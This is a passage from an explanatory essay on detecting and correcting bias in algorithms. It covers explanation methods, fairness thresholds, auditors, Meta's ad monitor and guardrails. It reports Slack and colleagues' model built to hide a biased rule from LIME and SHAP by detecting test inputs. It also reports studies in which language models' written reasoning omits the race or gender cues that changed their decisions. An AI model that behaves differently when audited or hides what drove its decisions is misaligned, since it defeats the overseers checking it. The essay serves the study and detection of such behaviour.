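O'Neil wants developers to state their guiding logic and the choices they made from the start. Wellner illustrates this with school systems that use an algorithm to find their worst teachers. If the algorithm uses only pupils' grades, the schools with the lowest grades will keep dismissing teachers, including good ones. Private schools eventually hire these teachers, and the public system stays weak. Any head teacher could foresee this without reading the code, but only if the developer says that grades are the only measure.

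Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard form for such disclosures in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, including combinations such as darker-skinned women. Cards for the face programs in *Gender Shades* could have shown buyers the high error rates for that group. But the provider writes the card and chooses the groups, so it may not have tested the group that fares worst.

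### Explaining a single decision

Decisions are easiest to explain when they come from a model that only adds up points. Suppose a lender whose loan officers used to mark women down trains such a model on its past loan decisions, after deleting the applicants' sex. In its records, 40% of women and 10% of men have taken a career break in the last five years, so the model learns to penalise career breaks. Yet people who took one repaid their loans as reliably as everyone else. Two new applicants, Anna and Ben, have the same income and the same debts.

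| | Points | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €30,000 | +2 per €1,000 | +60 | +60 |
| Debts of €4,000 | −3 per €1,000 | −12 | −12 |
| Career break in the last five years | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Total (pass mark: 40) | | 36, refused | 48, accepted |

Anyone can check this sum and see that the career break lowered Anna's score by as much as €6,000 of income would have raised it. De Laat prefers models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate, and Amsterdam chose a readable model to flag welfare applications. But nothing on Anna's score sheet looks biased. It lists income, debts and a gap in employment, which all sound like things a careful lender would check, and it doesn't mention sex. To recognise the bias, she would have to know who takes career breaks and whether they repay their loans. Among applicants with her income and debts, the model accepts 90% of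 men and 60% of women. Anna can't see that difference from her own file, but a tester with a few hundred files would soon notice it.

Many models are too complex for anyone to check in this way. Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a decision without looking inside the model. One of them, LIME, works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file by randomly changing the values.
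2. It runs the model on each copy and records the result.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It looks for a simple points formula that gives nearly the same results as the model on these copies.

The points in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ closeness(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + complexity(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy and the sum runs over all the copies. The formula only has to match the model for people similar to the applicant, so another applicant may get a different one.

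SHAP, another common method, starts from the average result and replaces typical values with the applicant's own, one at a time. The lender's average applicant earns €34,000 and owes €3,000, and a quarter of all applicants have taken a career break, so the average score is 68 − 9 − 3 = 56. Putting in Anna's income lowers the score by 8 points, her debts by 3 and her career break by 9, which gives her score of 36. The order of these steps makes no difference when a model only adds up points, but it does in other models, so SHAP estimates each input's average contribution over all possible orders. Both methods would give sex a contribution of zero, because sex is not an input.

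A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's file that would have reversed the decision. A program finds it by searching for the altered file that is closest to the real one and gets the other result. Anna is 4 points short and each €1,000 of income is worth 2 points, so the lender could tell her that she would have been accepted with €2,000 more income. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed these explanations in 2017 so that people could learn what they could do differently without the company having to reveal its model. The explanation is true and may help Anna, but it draws her attention to her salary, when she would also have been accepted without the career break. The lender decides which of the two explanations she hears, and a program that suggests only changes people can still make would leave out the career break.

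### Explanations that hide bias

Anna's lender gave her honest explanations, but a dishonest company could manipulate its explanations, because LIME and SHAP test a model on altered files describing people who do not exist. Many of these files look odd, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a program to tell them from real ones. They then built a model that applied a biased rule to real files and a harmless rule to altered ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions only when they detected an official test.

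In one dataset of 6,172 Florida defendants, the biased rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. The table shows how often the trick removed race or sex from the top of the explanation, and how often the two-rule model decided real cases the same way as the biased rule alone.

| Dataset | LIME: bias hidden | LIME: same decisions | SHAP: bias hidden | SHAP: same decisions |
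|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants (race) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in American communities (race) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit records (sex) | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The experiment shows what a dishonest company could do, not that any company has done it. It helps examiners to use both LIME and SHAP, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) also proposes a way to protect the methods. The simplest defence is to ignore the explanations and count the decisions by race. Such a count would have immediately shown that no African American defendant received a low-risk label.

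### Do explanations help people notice unfair decisions?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The participants had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender. For the others, it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some people in each group also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

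The chart helped participants recognise the unfairness when "gender" was one of its bars. When the bar was labelled "university", the chart had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was. In both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who did not. The researchers suggest that the charts may have helped participants rationalise the model's predictions instead of questioning them.

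After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had failed a common test of fairness. In the university version, they also explained that a model can discriminate through proxies, and showed some participants which universities women mostly attend. Participants who had both the charts and this information became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women. The charts became useful once people knew what to look for. Anna's lender could similarly print on the score sheet that career breaks are four times as common among women, but few lenders would choose to disclose that.

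Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging but weak result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for African American and for White candidates was 26.6 percentage points alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the chart added.

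However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. When they decided alone, they saw only four candidates from each group, so one mistake changed accuracy for that group by 25 points and large gaps could arise by chance. Someone who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, as these participants were on average, would show gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. Chance alone could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, although the researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter.

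### Does a language model's written reasoning admit bias?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This "chain of thought" is in plain English and needs no separate explanation method, but it can mislead, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). When they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", the models tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social groups, the models justified stereotyped answers without acknowledging the stereotype.

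Newer models do much the same in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or White candidate, or from a man or woman. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With no other context added, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found.

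The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now invited some groups up to 12 percentage points more often than others, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. When no name indicated a candidate's race, some models also favoured those whose CV mentioned a historically Black college.

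None of this appeared in the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had another model review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name did. The candidate's race or gender never appeared as a factor in its reasoning about these CVs.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search. A language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. It then writes two versions of each application that differ only in that attribute. If the tested model's decisions change in one direction significantly more often than in the other, the attribute has an effect. The researchers call the effect "unverbalized" if the model cites the attribute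 in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found that factors the models didn't mention affected decisions in every model. The unmentioned effects of gender and race were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and all favoured women and minorities. In one example, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, although the applicant's finances were the same in both versions. In one answer the debt was an insurmountable problem, and in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

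However, the models did mention some of the attributes that affected their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many significant effects because the models had mentioned the attribute often enough. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such attributes the most, citing one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the researchers' method also counts mentions that don't acknowledge any influence, such as when Grok noted loan applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant.

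*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model received. That is reasonable for many purposes, since no explanation lists every influence, but it doesn't help someone checking for bias, because the missing influence is the one they need to know about. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't reliably remove bias either. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, it removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap came back when they told the models to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some of them.

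That study also found bias in a different direction. Its anonymised CVs still contained clues such as languages and hobbies, and the models favoured Chinese and White men over Malay and Indian women. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), several studies, including one of 22 models and 70 professions, have found a preference for women, but the direction may depend on how the task is framed and the language of the job description. An employer therefore can't infer from published research which groups its own system favours.

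### Testing from outside

Researchers could detect these hiring biases by submitting pairs of applications and comparing the decisions, without any explanation from the model or its developer. In 2017, de Laat considered such testing laborious and thought it could yield only limited information. Language models have since made it much less laborious, because they can suggest what to vary and write the test cases. The method of Arcuschin and colleagues found effects that researchers had not specified in advance, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. When the team secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases, the method detected 85% of the biases.

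Outside testing still misses bias based on any attribute that neither the testers nor their software identifies. It also requires access. Anyone can pay to send thousands of test CVs to a commercial language model, but a bank would not accept thousands of fictitious loan applications from strangers.

### Changing a model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias they had found, by editing the models' activations. These are the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it reads a text. The researchers ran each model on short texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, and the position of a text's activations along that direction roughly indicates which group the model associates with the text.

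While the model is in use, the edit moves every text to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction (of length 1), v · u is the text's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. For example, if texts about White people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit gives every CV a position of 1. The edit changes nothing else in the activations, so the model can still use the information about the candidate's experience.

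The researchers tested the edit on four models with public weights, and it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, usually to below 1. It also worked when the model had inferred race from a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using texts that stated or implied race in other ways. On a test of general knowledge, three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The edit worked better than instructions in the prompt. Publishing weights has a practical benefit here, because an employer that rents a closed model can't make the edit and has to rely on the provider.

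The edit removes only biases that someone has thought to look for. The researchers covered two races and two genders but did not test combinations, such as Black women separately from Black men. A developer who wanted to protect disabled applicants would have to decide which texts represent disability and then find another direction.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often object that transparency would give their trade secrets to competitors. De Laat and Wellner answer that an official body can examine a system in confidence, as regulators do with new drugs. Outside testers only need to see a system's decisions. Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish everything, since training data may contain real people's financial or medical records.

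Another objection is that people will game a system once they know how it works. De Laat finds this unconvincing for rankings. A hotel that learns that cleanliness counts will clean its rooms, which is what the ranking is meant to encourage. But a lender's model uses indirect signs that someone will repay. If it considered how many credit cards applicants had, they could cancel a few without becoming more likely to repay, and the model would become less accurate. Tax and security authorities keep their profiles secret for similar reasons. De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should see everything, but the general public normally should not.

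Many of the inputs that carry bias are the hardest to game. People can't change where they went to college, and Anna can't undo her career break. A lender could disclose with little risk that it uses such facts, and these disclosures would help most in finding proxies.

### Being able to act

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system and still be unable to hold anyone accountable for it. Transparency can leave power unchanged, so that a company discloses a practice and continues it. It can also burden individuals, who have to find the information, understand it and act on it. A company can hide important information by publishing too much, and a system may change before anyone has finished studying it. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to examine the organisations that build and use a system as well as its code.

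Anna's case fits their argument. Even if she worked out how much the career break had counted against her, she could only complain to the lender that had refused her or try another one, which might use a similar model. But disclosure can work when it embarrasses someone who can fix the problem. It seems to have worked on the vendors that *Gender Shades* named because they had reputations to protect, even though the women in the photographs had no power over them.

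The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to put the same kind of pressure on companies that build large, general-purpose AI models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their data or let outsiders test a model before release. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people use their models.

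The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, explains that the 2025 edition made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. They conclude that the large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM's score suggests that trade secrets do not prevent a company from disclosing a great deal, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to be more open.

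The index measures how much companies disclose about their models, not whether the models are fair. A company can earn a point for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks, whatever the evaluation found. An employer that wants to know whether IBM's model treats men's and women's CVs alike therefore still has to test it.

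## Can a second algorithm detect and correct bias?

Software that sends paired CVs to a hiring model and compares the decisions is a simple supervising algorithm, though it only reports what it finds. Zou and Schiebinger proposed a more general "AI audit", in which one algorithm systematically probes another for biases in the model and its training data so that developers can correct them. Their auditor searched a word embedding for analogies about gender and found that the embedding matched "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". Embeddings made from each decade's books also showed how stereotypes changed. The words linked with Asian Americans went from "monstrous" and "barbaric" in 1910 to "inhibited" and "sensitive" in 1990.

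Developers can then move the points that represent the words so that, for example, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a program can still identify which jobs are stereotypically female. An auditor that measures only the distance to "she" and "he" would wrongly report that the bias was gone.

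Wellner uses the term "machine education" for supervising software that identifies biases and alters the data, acting as a "moral compass" for the system. It can do this before the system has treated anyone badly. The software can be an independent program, a feature of the existing system, or half of a generative adversarial network, in which two models train together, one producing examples and the other checking them for faults.

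### A separate pass mark for each group

Some supervising algorithms leave a model's scores alone and change only the pass mark. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose a pass mark for each group so that error rates match. The method works even when the model's code is secret, because it needs only people's scores, their groups and a record of what later happened to them.

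Suppose a lender has scored 100 past applicants from each of two groups and knows who would have repaid a loan.

| Score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 48 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 50 to 59 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Below 50 | 6 | 22 | 8 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

With a pass mark of 60 for everyone, 80% of the people in group A who would repay get a loan, but only 40% of those in group B do. Hardt and colleagues define "equal opportunity" as the absence of this gap:

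P(accepted | would repay, group A) = P(accepted | would repay, group B)

A stricter condition, "equalized odds", requires the same equality for people who would default. The table shows how the lender could meet each condition.

| Rule | Repayers accepted, A | Repayers accepted, B | Defaulters accepted, A | Defaulters accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 60 for everyone | 48/60 = 80% | 16/40 = 40% | 8/40 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
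| Equal opportunity: 60 for A, 50 for B | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% | 8/40 = 20% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Equalized odds: 60 for everyone, then a coin toss for A | 24/60 = 40% | 16/40 = 40% | 4/40 = 10% | 6/60 = 10% |

Lowering group B's pass mark to 50 gives loans to 16 more people who will repay and to 12 who won't. This can't equalise both rates, because the score predicts repayment less well in group B. One way to equalise both is to return the pass mark to 60 and use coin tosses to refuse loans to half of the group A applicants who pass. The rates then match exactly, but group B gets no more loans than it did originally.

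Hardt and colleagues tested the conditions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for an imaginary lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one pass mark for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than their White or Asian counterparts. The single pass mark earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds, and 69.8% for accepting the same share of every group. Equalized odds lowered profit so much because it has to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

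The method relies on records of true outcomes. A real lender seldom knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate part of the first table. The records must also measure the right outcome. For example, separate pass marks could not have fixed the American health score, because it predicted cost instead of need.

### Finding groups that nobody named

Someone who sets pass marks by sex may miss a problem that affects only darker-skinned women. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, built an auditor that looks for such groups by itself. It needs a modest set of examples with correct answers, and works as follows:

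1. It compares the model's predictions with the correct answers.
2. It trains a second, simple model to predict from each person's data how wrong the first model will be.
3. If the second model succeeds, the first one must be making systematic errors about some recognisable kind of person. The auditor shifts the predictions for those people in the right direction.
4. It repeats the search on the corrected predictions until it finds no pattern above a set limit.

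The corrected system is "multiaccurate" if, for every test c that the auditor can run,

average of c(x) × [f(x) − y(x)] ≤ α

where f(x) is the prediction for person x, y(x) is the correct answer and α is the limit. In the simplest case c(x) is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. If a group makes up 10% of the population and the predictions for it are too high by 0.3 on average, the left side is 0.03. If the group makes up only 1%, the same error gives 0.003. With α at 0.01 the auditor would correct the predictions for the larger group and ignore the smaller one, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

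Kim and colleagues tried this on a program that guessed gender from photographs. They had trained it on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and it was right 98.4% of the time on similar pictures. They then tested it on the more varied faces that Buolamwini and Gebru had collected for *Gender Shades*, and gave the auditor 855 of these faces without information on race or skin colour.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
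|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 39.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| After five rounds of correction | 12.5% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| After partial retraining on the same faces | 6.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In the first round, the three faces the auditor scored as most affected all belonged to women, both Black and White. In the second round, all three belonged to darker-skinned women, a group nobody had defined for it. Retraining worked better, but it requires access to the inside of the program, which a customer of a commercial service rarely has.

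The test set had only 415 people, so the increase for men amounts to about three extra mistakes, compared with about 24 fewer for darker-skinned women. A larger test, on 6,880 photographs, was less favourable. The error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% for women but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men, which works out to about 170 fewer mistakes about women and 135 more about men. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee, which limits how far errors can rise in any group the auditor checks but doesn't rule out an increase. A company would still have to decide whether it accepted more mistakes about men in return for fewer about women.

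### Monitoring a system while it runs

A system that was fair when it was tested may not stay fair, so some supervising algorithms run continuously. Meta, which owns Facebook, built one under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how this Variance Reduction System works. It compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the "eligible audience", the users who fit the advertiser's criteria, and calculates

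variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of the eligible audience − share of displays|

People in the eligible audience count in proportion to how many advertisements of any kind they have recently seen. If this weighted audience is half men and half women but women receive 60% of the displays, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each user's attention, and when the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 displays, 91.7% must have a variance below 10% by gender, and 81% must have a variance below 10% by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

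Imana and colleagues ran real advertisements in pairs, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but the advertisements that used it reached fewer people and cost more per person, so fewer people saw housing or job advertisements for the same budget (Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit). An alternative method, which splits an advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and is not inherent in reducing bias.

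The settlement's definition of success left room for this result. It counts displays instead of people. Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each. Showing it again to 200 of those women brings the displays to 600 for each gender and the variance to zero, but no additional woman has seen it. The target also gives an advertisement with 1,000 displays the same weight as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet it by correcting mainly small campaigns, though Imana and colleagues don't show that it does. The official reviewer, whom Meta pays, checks the calculation using totals that Meta supplies every four months. These totals don't include costs, and the reviewer places no test advertisements, so the review could not have revealed the higher prices.

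### Blocking biased text

A supervising algorithm can also suppress the output of a program that writes text, which has no pass mark to adjust. Gmail's Smart Compose feature suggests how to continue an email. Wellner recounts that when a user typed "I am meeting an investor next week", it suggested "Do you want to meet him?" and never offered "her". Google responded by blocking gendered pronouns from the suggestions, according to the 2018 Reuters report she cites.

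The block stopped Google from implying that investors are men, and it probably inconvenienced users little, since they can type a pronoun themselves. But it acts only on the output. The underlying model would presumably still assign "him" a higher probability than "her" after "investor", and this could influence suggestions that contain no pronoun. Users can also no longer see the bias and complain about it. As alternatives, Wellner mentions changing the algorithm so that it also suggests "her" or showing several options.

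Guardrails apply the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. A guardrail is usually a language model itself, and it labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three guardrails in June 2026: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from academic research. They also tested four filters that developers use to clean training data. Hatebase and Shutterstock are lists of slurs and sexual words, while Dolma and HateBERT are trained classifiers.

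The researchers collected sentences from 102,727 web documents and identified those that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table shows how often each system flagged the sentences in each category.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
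| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails together erase marginalised groups from language models' training data and output. But Hatebase and Dolma flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and two of the guardrails flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than those about men.

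These rates also come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, often because of a sexual word, so they don't describe ordinary text. If web pages that mention transgender people in this sample are more often pornographic, a guardrail that reacted only to sexual content would produce the same gap. The figures for Central America are so close to 100% that many of the sentences may come from one kind of page. Changing "transgender" to "cisgender" in the same sentences and running the guardrail again would show whether it reacts to the word or to sexual content. The audit did not include this test, which is similar to using paired CVs to detect bias in hiring.

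Two linguistics students on an internship also read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove them, agreeing with each other on 85%. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sentences they would have kept included a description of a drag queen in a story, apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera, and an explanation of how to examine a wart, which Dolma had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and such sentences are harder than usual. They also asked the students about removing a document, while a guardrail normally screens a conversation. The 91.3% is therefore good evidence that guardrails often flag harmless text about these groups, but it doesn't estimate how often guardrails are wrong in everyday use.

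### Bias in the judges

Automated moderation had this problem before guardrails existed. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Programs trained on those labels learned the same bias and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The error came from annotators who didn't know how a community speaks, and the programs repeated it on a much larger scale.

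Modern language models were trained on far more dialect than those programs, but they can still judge it harshly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that models tended to assign less prestigious jobs to writers of texts in African American English, although nobody had mentioned race. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models usually agreed with people about which of two answers was better, but the order of the answers also affected their choices, and they favoured longer answers.

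Such judges increasingly shape the models they supervise. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, used one to train bias out of a small language model, Phi-2. They first had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet read sets of four sentences and pick the most and the least biased. From these choices they trained a compact "reward model", which gives any text a score. For each training prompt, Phi-2 then wrote four answers, and the training method calculated for each one

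advantage = (its reward − average reward of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four rewards

If the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. This method works without anyone defining a perfectly unbiased answer, because the least biased answer gets a positive advantage even when all four are biased.

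The average toxicity of Phi-2's texts about different groups fell from 0.0293 to 0.0140, and its score on a test of factual knowledge did not fall. Phi-2 improved less on questions that invite a stereotype but don't give enough information for an answer. It correctly identified these as unanswerable 31.2% of the time, up from 27.5%. On another model, Llama 3.2, this method and the two older ones that Reddy and colleagues compared it with all made performance on these questions worse. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few questions of this kind.

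People had little part in this process. Language models supplied the labels, and the researchers checked the reward model against Perspective, another automated classifier. The correlation between the two was only 0.47. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity. To test for it, they repeated the training with a reward model based on human labels. Toxicity still fell, to 0.0219, though by less than with labels from language models. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on language models grading one another.

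A lower toxicity score can also reflect evasion. Given a sentence claiming there was "a jihadist" in the White House, the retrained model continued with a remark about a friend who used to be in the US Army, which neither repeated the insult nor answered it.

### Supervision without group labels

Many organisations don't know their applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law may restrict them from recording it. Even those that do know may not be allowed to use it. In the lending example, separate pass marks mean that someone from group B with a score of 55 gets a loan while someone from group A with the same score doesn't. Anti-discrimination law may well forbid this, even if the lender has good reasons for it.

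This objection is strongest against separate pass marks, which require knowing every applicant's group when the decision is made. Other methods need less information about groups. Kim's auditor corrected errors for darker-skinned women without any group labels, and Meta's system uses estimates of race, though estimates based on surnames and postcodes will misclassify many people. But the results are hard to check without group labels. Kim and colleagues point out that they could report how much each group had gained only because someone had labelled the test photographs by gender and skin colour.

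Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used data from a large American population survey to test how missing demographic labels affect an automated audit that compares several methods of reducing bias and recommends one. Hiding labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random starting point changed it in 53.8%. Moderate gaps in the labels therefore affected the recommendation less than chance did. With no labels, however, the methods gave the same results as training without any correction. Tomar kept every label for the evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that an organisation can measure bias without them.

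As a compromise, an organisation could collect labels from a small group of volunteers and use them only for testing. Kim's auditor needed fewer than a thousand faces. The organisation could then detect most large gaps without storing everyone's ethnicity, although small minorities would again be the hardest to protect.

### Equality that makes people worse off

The coin toss in the lending example made the two groups equal by taking loans away from group A. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit have long discussed this problem as the "levelling-down objection" to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods of making AI fair also level down. Fairness measures usually record only the difference between groups, so an algorithm can satisfy them by improving one group's results or worsening the other's.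 In cancer detection, worse results mean that the program misses more people who have cancer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody and serve only to make two numbers equal. In their view, imposing such losses harms people arbitrarily, undermines solidarity between groups and wastes an opportunity to help those who were worse off to begin with. They don't object when one group's loss is another's gain. For example, if there are ten jobs and a fairer program gives two more of them to women, two fewer go to men.

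Tomar's experiment suggests that such losses are common. Using separate thresholds for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives both possible outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of cases.

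Hardt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and saw an advantage in it. If a company has to treat everyone as badly as it treats the group it understands least, it loses money until it learns to predict better for that group, for example by collecting better data. The argument is plausible for a lender that bears the cost itself. Meta, however, passed the cost of its monitor on to advertisers, so it has much less reason to improve.

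Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "minimum rate constraints", with which the supervising algorithm would require every group to reach an acceptable level, but not require the groups to be equal. If the lender had to accept at least 80% of the people in each group who would repay, it could comply by lowering group B's pass mark, but not by using the coin toss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the goal of equality but adding a baseline for each group, so that a system can't reach equality by levelling down. Both proposals answer the objection in principle, but a lower pass mark also means 12 more people in group B with debts they can't repay. Whoever sets a minimum rate must therefore consider what a loan does to someone who defaults.

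### Deciding what counts as bias

A supervising algorithm needs a definition of bias, and the three guardrails show how much these definitions differ. Stranisci and colleagues also ran them on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. About two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. Llama-Guard's list of harms comes from Meta's usage policy, so a developer who installs it also adopts Meta's priorities.

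People disagree about these questions as well. The two students wanted to remove 41 sentences because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but they wanted to keep 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Reddy and colleagues had to make a similar judgement about their own model when they gave it a sentence about an activist with a gap for "he" or "she", and it wrote "the activist". They count this as a success because the model avoided an assumption about gender, but it could also be counted as an error because the model used neither pronoun.

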